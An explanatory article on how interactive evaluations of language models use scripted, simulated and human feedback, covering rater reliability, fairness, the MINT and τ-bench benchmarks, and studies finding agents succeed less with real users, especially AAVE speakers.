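# Simulated and single-rater human feedback in interactive evaluations of language models

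## What is an interactive evaluation, and who can supply the feedback?

An interactive evaluation is a test of an AI system in which the system's later steps depend on replies it receives during the test. In many tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the evaluator asks a fixed set of questions and marks one answer to each. In an interactive evaluation, the system can ask for missing facts, try something that fails, or receive a criticism and revise. The feedback provider, which supplies the replies, may be a script, another language model or a person.

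Suppose a model must work out the final price of a $50 item after a 20% discount and then 10% tax. It subtracts the tax rate from the discount, takes 10% off and answers $45. One reviewer replies "wrong". The model then takes 30% off, answers $35 and runs out of attempts. Another reviewer responds to the same $45 answer by explaining that the tax applies to the discounted price. The model then adds $4 tax to $40 and answers $44, which is correct.

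Neither reviewer made a mistake, but the model fails with the terse one and succeeds with the helpful one. The terse reply tests whether the model can find its own error, while the hint tests whether it can use advice. A reviewer who simply wrote "$44" would test very little. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus, and this applies equally to a human reviewer. If one laboratory tests its model with the terse reviewer and another uses the helpful one, the gap between their scores may come entirely from the reviewers.

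### The interaction loop

The exchange begins when the evaluator gives the system a task. The system takes a turn, in which it may reason in writing, run software, ask a question or propose an answer. A system that acts over several steps in this way is called an agent. The feedback provider sees some or all of the turn and replies. The testing software adds the reply to the conversation, which becomes the input for the system's next turn. This repeats until the system succeeds or reaches a limit on turns or attempts, or until the provider decides to stop. A person, a model or a program then scores the outcome, and sometimes the steps that led to it.

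In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation interactive only if what the system encounters next depends at least partly on what it did before, and if that dependence matters for the evaluation. Even a twenty-turn dialogue fails this requirement if every prompt is fixed in advance, while a two-turn exchange can meet it if a tool's output changes what the system has to deal with.

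Several choices in the feedback loop can change the score. The feedback provider may or may not know the correct answer, and may see the system's working or only its final proposal. The system may have two attempts or ten. Xuan and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to document how the system's counterpart behaves, along with the starting conditions, permitted actions and stopping rules. Without that record, two groups can believe they ran the same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) when they ran different ones.

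### What the provider does

The narrowest role for a person supplying feedback is to execute instructions. In a human-executor protocol, the person only carries out the system's instructions and reports what happened. This is difficult because a competent person may silently fix a bad instruction, and the system then gets credit for the person's skill.

A provider can also supply information as a user would. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, and the agent has to find out what it needs to know. The timing of the information matters because a customer who states every detail in the opening message saves the agent from having to ask, which makes the test easier than its designers intended.

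A teacher's job is to criticise attempts. MINT, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), covers a range of feedback from a "lazy user", who reports only that an answer is wrong, to a "patient teacher", who makes useful suggestions. The two reviewers in the shop example are near the ends of this range. The more a teacher helps, the harder it is to separate the system's contribution from the teacher's.

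Finally, a provider can judge the result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that evaluators use simulated users both to write the user's turns and to assess the agent's performance, and that a simulator can resemble people in one role but not the other. Evaluators can also give the two roles to different providers. In τ-bench, for example, a program scores the result by comparing the final state of a database with the expected one.

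The jobs overlap in ordinary conversation. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) classifies users' turns as containing no feedback, explicit praise, an explicit complaint, a request to try again or a request to continue. A request to try again is an instruction, but it also implies a judgment of the last answer. A customer who says thank you and leaves has also judged the work, whether or not the evaluator records it as a judgment.

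### Who or what can do it

The simplest source of feedback is a script. In *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025), a program responds to every wrong answer with the same message, telling the model to rethink and try another approach, for at most ten turns. All the methods compared receive this message. The test is only minimally interactive, because the model's answers determine whether the message is sent but don't affect its content. Scripts are less suitable for complicated work. *PersonaForge* (2026) argues that real users respond to files, command outputs and the assistant's earlier decisions, and that nobody can write those responses before the assistant has acted.

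A stand-in model is a language model that takes a person's place as feedback provider. It can read an attempt and reply to its content, and it can do so thousands of times without tiring. When it plays a customer or user with a goal of its own, it is called a simulated user. Wang and colleagues chose a stand-in model because people are expensive and apply inconsistent standards. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) adds that evaluators can control simulated users, which makes repeatable experiments possible. Evaluators still have to check against real people whether the replies are realistic.

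A single trained person understands the task and can notice failures that no prompt or script anticipated. The same person can also review every system, so that no system gets a stricter reviewer than another. But the feedback reflects that person's own standard, which may shift during the test because of practice, fatigue or a growing preference for one system's style. One person's replies also don't show how much a colleague's would have differed.

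Feedback from several people makes that difference measurable and comes closer to the variety of users a system will meet in practice, but it is usually the most expensive choice. *ChatBench* (2025) compared models working alone with models answering real users, and concluded that user data can change the verdict on a model and is costly to collect.

### Repeatable and still wrong

Reliability and validity are easy to confuse. Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. A rater is a person or model that scores a system's output or gives feedback during the test. Validity is how far a measurement reflects what the evaluator wants to measure, which here is performance with real people. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), random error, which changes from one repetition to the next, reduces reliability,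 while systematic error, which pushes results in the same direction each time, reduces validity.

Suppose that across all its real users, agent A would complete 60 of 100 tasks and agent B would complete 70. An evaluator tests both agents three times with a model standing in for users and three times with small groups of people.

| Feedback provider | Agent A, tasks completed | Agent B, tasks completed | Averages |
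|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in model | 80, 80, 80 | 75, 75, 75 | A 80, B 75 |
| Small groups of people | 56, 66, 58 | 72, 65, 73 | A 60, B 70 |

The stand-in model gives the same result every time, but it is wrong about both agents and about which is better, and a hundred more runs would repeat the mistake. The results from the groups of people vary enough that the middle run alone puts A ahead by a point. Averaging their three runs gives the right figures because the errors happen to cancel, as random errors tend to. Averaging would not remove the stand-in model's errors, which are systematic.

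The stand-in model's error has two parts. It adds 20 tasks to A's score and 5 to B's, an average of 12.5. This average reflects rater severity, a constant tendency to be strict or lenient with every system (here, lenient). Severity distorts the success rates but does not change the ranking as long as every system has the same rater. The rest of the error, 7.5 tasks up for A and 7.5 down for B, is rater-by-system interaction, a tendency to help or favour one system more than another. This interaction reversed the ranking, and using the same rater for every system does not remove it.

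Reproducibility further requires that other researchers can repeat the evaluation and obtain the same result. A reliable provider may be unavailable a year later because a company has withdrawn or updated the model behind it, or because the trained person has changed jobs. Chen recommends that researchers publish the frozen inputs of a study, since a recipe rerun months later "reproduces a different system". Saved conversations let others check the scoring, but they do not show how the provider would have replied to a new agent, which will say and do different things.

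### Reading an intraclass correlation

Researchers often report agreement among raters as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The ICC measures variation as variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives a made-up example in which the true differences between patients have a variance of 9.6 and the measurement errors have a variance of 12.8. The reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43, so more than half of the variation is error.

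With several raters the error has parts that correspond to those in the table above. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, split the variance of ratings into differences between the rated items (call it S), differences in rater severity (R), and the interaction of raters with items (I). If each rater scores each item only once, I also contains random noise, and nobody can separate the two. The formulas for agreement are then:

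ICC for one rater = S / (S + R + I)

ICC for the average of k raters = S / (S + (R + I) / k)

If S = 4, R = 1 and I = 3, the reliability of a single rater is 4/8, or 0.50. The reliability of the average of three such raters is 4 / (4 + 4/3), or 0.75, although no individual rater has improved. This increase is typical of real data. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions*, for instance, ratings of answer quality had an ICC of 0.524 for one rater and 0.768 for the mean of three.

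The relevant reliability figure depends on how the evaluation will run. If one person will give the feedback alone, the single-rater figure applies, even if three people took part in the reliability study. An evaluator who has used only one rater cannot calculate agreement between raters, and can check only whether that rater gives the same material the same score on another day. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat the raters in a study as the only raters of interest.

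If each rater scores all of the systems, a strict rater doesn't change their order. An evaluator who only needs the order can therefore drop R from the formula, which gives the ICC for consistency. In the example, this is 4/7, or 0.57, for one rater. An evaluator who wants to report actual success rates or scores needs the ICC for agreement, which keeps R.

Koo and Li suggest reading ICC values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and anything higher as excellent, though they note that there is no standard threshold. They apply these bands to the 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, so an estimate of 0.78 with an interval from 0.72 to 0.84 counts as moderate to good. A low ICC can result from similar systems rather than careless raters. If the systems in the example were nearly equal, with S at 0.5 instead of 4, the single-rater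 ICC would fall to 0.11 with the same rater error. Evaluators often face this situation when they compare leading models of similar ability.

A high ICC is no evidence of validity, because three raters who all overpraise fluent answers can agree almost perfectly. Evaluators also can't calculate an ICC directly from written feedback. They need numbers, such as the scores that raters give to attempts or the success rates that follow from their advice.

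### Three meanings of fairness

"Fairness" causes more confusion than reliability or validity because people who write about interactive evaluation use the word to mean different things. Human testing has the same problem. *Realizing fairness through accessibility for all test takers and for specific groups* (2025), a chapter in a handbook of educational measurement, lists several views of fairness from the profession's standards, including equitable treatment during the test, absence of measurement bias and access to what the test measures. All of these concern the test taker in a school exam, but the test taker in an AI evaluation is software, so the people with a stake in fairness are not the test takers.

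A fixed script is fair in that it treats the tested systems equally. But identical wording is probably too strict a form of equal treatment for a teacher or a customer, who has to respond to what each system did. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ask instead for comparable standards across agents. Two agents may then receive entirely different comments, as long as equally good work would earn equal approval.

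Equal representation means that the feedback provider stands in equally well for different groups of users. An evaluator can treat every agent identically and still not achieve this. For example, a simulated user may behave much like speakers of one dialect but quite unlike speakers of another, and the score then predicts performance for only some users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, treats such uneven faithfulness as a fairness question, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examines it separately from general validity.

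The cost of feedback affects who can run an evaluation. Wang and colleagues note that paying people for feedback is hardest for open-source communities with few resources, and Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about smaller research groups and independent evaluators. If only large companies can afford an evaluation, outsiders cannot check the companies' results.

The choice of provider can serve one of these aims at the expense of another. A script treats all systems alike and costs almost nothing, but it doesn't represent any particular user. A large panel of real users can represent many groups, but few academic laboratories can pay for one. If different people test different systems, one system may also get more lenient people. Having each person test every system prevents this, but people learn the tasks as they repeat them, so they know more by the time they test the last system.

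## How does a language model write feedback in place of a person, and is it as useful?

Researchers built models to stand in for users so that they would need less human-written training data, and evaluators later used such models in tests. In text-to-SQL, a program translates a question into a database query, and the user can point out mistakes in the result. One research group had paid ten crowd workers to write such corrections, and each correction took six minutes. In *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to write them instead. The model received the faulty query and a stilted, template-generated description of the error, which it rephrased as a user might. With simulated corrections and a fraction of the human ones, they trained an error-correcting system that performed about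 as well as one trained on the full human set. They evaluated the simulator by comparing its output with the templates instead of the human corrections, because some of the human corrections were inaccurate or incomplete.

Later in 2023, Wang and colleagues moved the idea from training to testing. In their benchmark MINT, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, commented on other models' work in progress. The models in that study are now several generations old, but researchers in 2025 and 2026 still used much the same setup.

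### The loop in MINT

MINT has 586 tasks, which Wang and colleagues selected from 29,307 in eight existing datasets. It has 316 reasoning tasks, mostly in mathematics, and 136 that ask for short Python programs. The other 134 are decision-making tasks in a text-only simulation of a household, where the model might have to find a lettuce, wash it and put it on the dining table. Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that need several turns, so they dropped those that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, could finish within two turns.

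In the "lazy user" baseline, the tested model gets up to five turns per task. In each turn it can reason in writing, and then it either runs code or proposes a solution. If it runs code, it receives the output or error message and is told how many turns it has left. It can propose only two solutions. The testing software compares each one with the correct answer and, if the first is wrong, replies only "Your answer is wrong."

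In the feedback condition, the rules stay the same, but GPT-4 also comments after every turn. It reads the task and the conversation so far, and is instructed to guide the model as a teacher would, without giving away the solution. By default, GPT-4 does not see the correct answer, so it has to judge the work itself.

GPT-4's judgment can be wrong. In one published example, GPT-3.5 had to find the product of the three roots of x³ − 3x − 5 = 0, which is 5. It made a sign error and calculated −5. GPT-4 praised the calculation and recommended submitting it, which used up one of GPT-3.5's two proposals. After the software rejected the answer, GPT-4 pointed out the sign error and wrote out the correct formula with the numbers filled in. GPT-3.5 ran the formula and answered 5. MINT counts this as a success for GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 first approved the mistake and then supplied the correction.

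Wang and colleagues measured a model's ability to use feedback as a difference:

feedback gain = success rate with GPT-4's comments − success rate with the lazy user

GPT-3.5 completed 51.4% of the tasks with comments and 36.2% without, a gain of 15.2 percentage points. All 20 models in the main comparison improved, by 1.7 to 17.2 points. GPT-4 did slightly worse with its own comments (68.8%) than without them (69.5%).

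Both conditions allow the same number of turns and proposals, so the subtraction removes the benefit of trying again, which can be large. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open-weight models up to ten attempts at problems in four areas. On olympiad mathematics, the models improved between the first attempt and the tenth by an average of 20.7 points without comments, and by 36.9 points with comments from whichever teacher model suited each of them best. Across the four areas, retrying alone produced between 43% and 56% of the improvement achieved with the best teachers. An evaluator who compared only first and last attempts would credit the feedback with roughly twice its real effect.

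### Which comments help

Wang and colleagues also varied the feedback that GPT-4 gave to GPT-3.5. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the lazy user.

| Feedback from GPT-4 | Reasoning | Decision-making | Code | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment after every turn | +13.4 | +24.6 | +9.6 | +15.1 |
| The same, but GPT-4 sees the reference answer | +16.9 | −9.0 | +18.4 | +11.4 |
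| Only "good" or "bad" after every turn | +2.2 | +6.0 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| Written comment only on proposed solutions | +5.3 | +4.5 | +0.7 | +4.1 |

Most of the gain came from explanations. When GPT-4 could say only whether a step was good or bad, the gain fell from 15.1 points to 2.7, and on the programming tasks it was just one extra success out of 136. The frequency of feedback also mattered. If GPT-4 commented only on proposed solutions, at most one comment per task could help, because the second proposal ends the task. The last two rows differ by only eight tasks, too few to rank these two kinds of feedback.

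Newer models also benefit from explanations. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question and compared telling them only that an answer was wrong with giving them written comments from GPT-4.1 mini, another OpenAI model. Unlike GPT-4 in MINT's default setting, GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answers, and software masked any final answer in its comments. With written comments, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than without them. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is eight problems. On a larger set of graduate-level science questions, the difference was 10.6 points.

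An explanation is useful only if the model giving it understands the problem. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini comment on each other's work, and compared the comments with reliable reports that stated only whether an answer was correct. GPT-5 mini did slightly better with GPT-5's comments than with the correctness reports, reaching 94.4% against 93.0% on one benchmark. On harder mathematics, where GPT-5 mini could initially solve only 62.5% of the problems, its comments helped GPT-5 less than the correctness reports did. In one comparison, GPT-5 reached 82.8% with correctness reports but only 74.5% with GPT-5 mini's comments.

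An evaluator can try to fix this by showing the feedback provider the reference answer. In MINT, this raised the gain on reasoning and code tasks, but GPT-3.5 did worse on the simulated household tasks than it did with no feedback. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reference confused GPT-4, which wrote the feedback. A household task has many correct solutions, and the reference shows only one. If GPT-3.5 starts by searching a different cupboard, a provider that compares its actions with the reference may object to a plan that would work.

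Cupiał and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tasks whose results software can check, using only Google's Gemma 4 models. Showing the teacher the answer helped most on a set of language puzzles, where success within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. In programming, where the teacher already saw test results, a reference solution made almost no difference. A reference seems most useful when the task has only one correct answer and the feedback provider cannot work it out, and risky when many good routes lead to the goal.

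### GPT-4's comments compared with people's

These gains don't show whether GPT-4's comments resemble a person's or are as useful. Wang and colleagues tested this with 113 trajectories, which are records of a model's turns on a task, from eight of the tested models. They picked a random turn in each trajectory and removed GPT-4's comment on that turn and everything after it. Two people, each covering about half of the trajectories, then wrote replacement comments as if they were talking to ChatGPT.

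Human writers took an average of 96 seconds per comment. At the average US private-sector wage then, $33.82 an hour, that comes to about $90 per 100 comments, not counting the cost of finding and training people. A full MINT run with GPT-4 feedback cost around $100 per tested model, which Wang and colleagues estimated was roughly 7% of the cost of human feedback. By that estimate, human feedback would have cost about $1,400 per model, or nearly $29,000 for all 20.

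Two other people compared the human comments with GPT-4's original comments. They judged which would be more helpful to the model and which sounded more human.

| Verdict on 113 pairs of comments | More helpful | More human-like |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's comment | 54.9% | 22.1% |
| Both equally | 36.3% | 69.9% |
| The person's comment | 8.8% | 8.0% |

The judges considered GPT-4's comment at least as helpful as the person's in 91.2% of cases. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 continue from each cut-off point, once with the person's comment and once with GPT-4's. It succeeded in 32.7% of cases with human feedback and 33.6% with GPT-4's. They concluded that GPT-4's simulated feedback is as helpful as human feedback.

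The judges' preference is clear, since they favoured GPT-4's comment 62 times and the person's only 10 times. The success rates are much weaker evidence. They correspond to 37 and 38 successes out of 113, a difference of one trajectory. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.327 × 0.673 / 113 + 0.336 × 0.664 / 113) = 0.063

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 12 points, so GPT-4's comments could be anywhere from 11 points worse than people's to 13 points better. For comparison, the gain from GPT-4's comments in the earlier experiment was 15.1 points.

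The margin of error is probably smaller than 12 percentage points, because GPT-3.5 continued from the same 113 starting points with both kinds of comment. The margin depends on how often the two outcomes differed, which Wang and colleagues do not report. If they differed in 21 cases, for example, it would be about 8 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the two sets as independent would need about 1,900 trajectories to reduce it to 3 percentage points. At 90 cents each, the human comments would cost about $1,700, so a much stronger test was affordable even in 2023.

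The experiment also had no condition in which GPT-3.5 continued without a comment, so similar success rates could mean that the two kinds of comment helped equally or that neither helped much. Models often fail to act on good advice. Jiang and colleagues examined the questions that two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten attempts. On four benchmarks, they attributed between 63% and 100% of these errors to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. In MINT, a Vicuna model kept putting stray backslashes into its code even though GPT-4 objected to them turn after turn. Wang and colleagues traced the error to the model's training data. A human teacher would probably have had no more success, so a comparison based on such cases would make human and GPT-4 feedback look equally useful.

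This might explain why the judges strongly preferred GPT-4's comments even though there was only one more success with them. Another possibility is that the judges rewarded comments that sounded thorough but were no more useful in practice.

The experiment also did not measure how much people differ from each other. Only one person wrote feedback for each trajectory, so we can't tell whether the other writer would have made the same comment or led GPT-3.5 to a different result. The 32.7% is an average over two people's work on different trajectories, and feedback from another pair might have produced a much higher or lower figure. Wang and colleagues had given people's inconsistent standards as one reason to use GPT-4, but their design could not show how inconsistent people are on these tasks. They also report no figure for agreement between the two judges.

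On tasks with checkable answers, two judges usually found GPT-4's comments at least as helpful as those written by two people. Any difference in how the GPT-4 and human comments affected one model was too small to detect in 113 trajectories. A novice's comments might differ from an expert's by more than either differs from GPT-4's.

### Preferences and moral questions

Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may not cover the full range of real users' responses, especially on tasks such as policy-making that require nuanced judgments about human values. MINT has no tasks of this kind. A teacher's comment on a mathematics problem can be right or wrong, but only the person concerned can settle what they want or believe.

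In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested how a model can best learn a person's preferences. Each of the 388 participants had five minutes to write a description, label examples or answer questions from GPT-4, and then judged a set of new cases. Li and colleagues checked how well GPT-4 could predict those judgments, which were about which online articles the person would read, which strings of text look like valid email addresses, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

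They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the participants. Each simulated participant had a short description to follow. For the articles it was a biographical sketch, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons and learns languages. For the email addresses it was a formatting rule, and for the moral question it was an ethical theory such as Kant's. If simulated participants are good substitutes, the methods that work best with them should also work best with people. This was generally true for the articles and email addresses, but not for the moral question.

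Li and colleagues tested six methods with people on articles and four on each of the other subjects, so each result in the comparison is based on only a few data points. The comparison is also about how the methods rank, and simulated participants could produce the right ranking without answering as any particular person would.

Still, the moral result fits the warning from MINT, and Li and colleagues suggest that a single short description may not capture the subtleties of moral reasoning. For example, it is hard to derive one real participant's answer from the name of an ethical theory. The participant accepted theft to feed a starving child but objected to taking bread from a closed shop, because a thief would damage the shop while getting in.

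People can also be wrong about their own preferences. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A simulated participant with a fixed formatting rule does not revise it. This difference did not distort the ranking of methods for email, but it would matter in a test of how well an agent handles users who change their minds.

### What real users add

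A real user can also know things that the models do not. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much models gain from users' complaints, first with artificial errors and then with real conversations.

The artificial errors were introduced into answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, many about code and mathematics. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer, for example by deleting a crucial condition or swapping cause and effect. It also wrote short, casual complaints like those a user might type. Some explained how to fix the error, some only identified the problem, and some said only that the answer was wrong. Two models then revised the faulty answers with and without a complaint.

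Without a complaint, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 49%. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of complaint added to these rates.

| Complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | +9 | +32 |
| What the problem is | +6 | +17 |
| Only that the answer is wrong | +3 | +10 |

As in MINT, specific feedback helped more than a verdict, and the weaker model had more to gain. However, the model that wrote the complaints had also inserted the errors, so it did not have to find them, as a model replacing a person in an ordinary evaluation would.

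The second part used 1,000 real complaints from a public collection of conversations between people and models. When shown the complaint, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without it. Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. The size of these gains is uncertain because another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the issue. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared its judgments with a person's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the artificial errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. The test is also somewhat circular, because a revision is less likely to do what a user asked if the reviser never saw the request.

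Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the issue. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better of the two revisions without showing it the complaint. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected one in 55% of the artificial cases and 34% of the real ones. When Qwen3-8B had written them, the figures were 81% and 54%.

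The reason may be that models are worse at recognising a correction they could not have made themselves. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions. It picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but only 72% of the time when it had needed the complaint to fix it.

This is a problem for stand-in models, because a model that cannot tell the corrected answer from the faulty one would probably not have made the user's complaint either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test this directly, since they did not have a model write feedback on the real conversations to compare with the users' own. The low agreement on real complaints also makes the 34% less trustworthy than the 55% from the artificial errors, which is close to chance.

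The study probably understates what users contribute, because it left out complaints that apply to only one person. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and mentioned only later that it should be vegan. The study used a model to filter the real feedback, and 48% was kept as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A model standing in for the user can't infer requirements specific to one person, so the evaluator has to write them into its instructions, as the designers of benchmarks with simulated customers do.

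## Do agents succeed as often with simulated users as with real ones?

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) provides such instructions for 165 customer-service tasks. A language model plays the customer, the agent tries to help, and a program scores the result. In 2026, two research groups kept the tasks and the scoring but had people play the customer. Both found that agents succeeded less often with people than with typical simulated customers. The size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it and on how well paid participants can play customers.

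### How τ-bench works

The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task has a written instruction that only the simulated customer receives. In one shop task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The instruction adds that Davis is in debt, sad and "very brief".

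The agent gets a policy document and a set of tools for reading and changing the shop's database. Under the policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis can't do both. The agent has to find the order, notice the conflict, report savings of $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange, and process only the return. It can take at most 30 actions, including messages and tool calls.

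In the original version, GPT-4 played the customer. At each turn, it wrote the next message based on the instruction and the conversation so far, without access to the agent's database queries. It ended the conversation by sending a stop signal.

A program then checks that the final database exactly matches the expected one and that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer asked for, here "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that fails either check scores zero. Yao and colleagues ran trials and revised the instructions until each task had only one correct final database.

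This makes scoring fast and objective, but the score also depends on how closely the customer follows the instruction. If Davis decided halfway through to keep the bottle, even a flawless agent would fail. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could also pass while breaking the shop's policy, for example by processing the return without asking for confirmation.

They also examined whether the simulated customer was causing failures. In a sample of 50 failed airline conversations, they attributed 2% of the failures to the basic simulator. They then reviewed 40 failed shop conversations and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions and the rest to the agent. But a simulator can be unrealistic without causing failures. A customer who is always clear and patient makes the agent's job easier than it would be in a real shop.

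### People in the customer's place

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested this on the shop tasks. They first ran every task five times with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels, from zero successes to five, and chose three tasks from each. This selection fixed the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks at 50%.

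About 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer, while GPT-4o remained the agent. Each completed four tasks, two from the three harder levels and two from the three easier ones. Seshadri and colleagues had removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions. They told participants to complete every request and not to invent information, but otherwise to behave naturally.

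They summarised the difference between people and simulated customers with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success rate with people at level i − success rate with simulated users at level i|

Here wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at level i. At the hardest level, the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, but it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. At the level where it had succeeded with the simulated customer 60% of the time, it succeeded with US participants 39.0% of the time, a gap of 21 points. If each level has a sixth of the conversations, these two levels contribute 5.1 and 3.5 points to the six-level total of 15.1, and the gaps at the other four levels average just under 10 points.

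The overall success rate was 45.2% with US participants and 50% with simulated customers. The simulated customers made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and others look easier, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. An evaluator would therefore have got a reasonable estimate of the average, but would have been misled more often about which tasks the agent struggles with.

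### How much of this is regression to the mean?

Some of the calibration error would have appeared even with a perfect simulator, because agents are inconsistent and five runs give only a rough measure of a task's difficulty. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed 61.2% of shop tasks in a single run but succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than 25% of them. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 60%, five runs will produce exactly three successes only about 35% of the time.

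A task that the agent fails five times in a row is therefore probably a hard task on which the agent also had bad luck. In five more runs, the agent would probably do better even with the same simulated customer. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs both to choose the tasks and to compare simulated customers with people, so luck in those runs counts as simulator error. At the hardest level, where the simulated success rate is zero, any success with people increases the error.

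For a rough estimate of the size, suppose the true success rates of tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and each task has the same true rate with simulated customers as with people. Tasks with k successes in five runs then have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Successes in five simulated runs | Simulated success rate | Expected rate with people if the simulator is perfect | Expected gap |
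|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 14 points |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| 2 | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| 4 | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| 5 | 100% | 86% | 14 points |

These gaps average 8.6 points. Each level has only three tasks, which may by chance be unusually hard or easy, and this raises the expected calibration error to about 11 points. If the spread of task difficulty is fitted to GPT-4o's published τ-bench scores, the error is about 10 points. By this estimate, the design of the comparison could account for around two thirds of the 15.1 points.

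The part of the difference that regression to the mean doesn't explain may be real. US participants succeeded at the hardest level about twice as often as the calculation predicts, and the success rate at the 60% level was 39.0%, compared with a predicted 57%. But with only three tasks per level, an unlucky choice of tasks could produce much of this difference too.

Seshadri and colleagues also repeated the simulation with an instruction to use fewer polite phrases, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. They concluded that the difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. On the assumptions above, however, about 11 tasks would move even if the simulation were repeated unchanged.

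New simulated runs on the chosen tasks would have removed most of the problem, since luck in the selection would no longer affect the comparison. Five more runs of the 18 tasks, or 90 conversations, would cost about $55 at the prices Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-4o as the agent and GPT-4 as the customer (61 cents per conversation).

### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues gave every group of participants the same 18 tasks and compared each group's results with the same simulated results, so regression to the mean can't explain differences between the groups. The US participants, who reported their own race and dialect, were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

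| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
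| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English. In a statistical model that accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high with Standard American English speakers. The gap was widest among participants aged 55 and over, at nearly 19 points, but that comparison included only 22 AAVE speakers.

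The higher calibration error for AAVE speakers mostly reflects the agent's lower success rate with them. The average gap across levels can't be smaller than the gap between the overall averages. With AAVE speakers, the agent's success rate was 10.6 points below the simulated 50%, so the calibration error had to be at least roughly that large. With speakers of Standard American English, the overall rates were almost equal, and the remaining 11.7 points of calibration error are about what the calculation above predicts for a perfect simulator. The practical problem is that the agent served AAVE speakers worse, and testing with simulated customers didn't reveal it.

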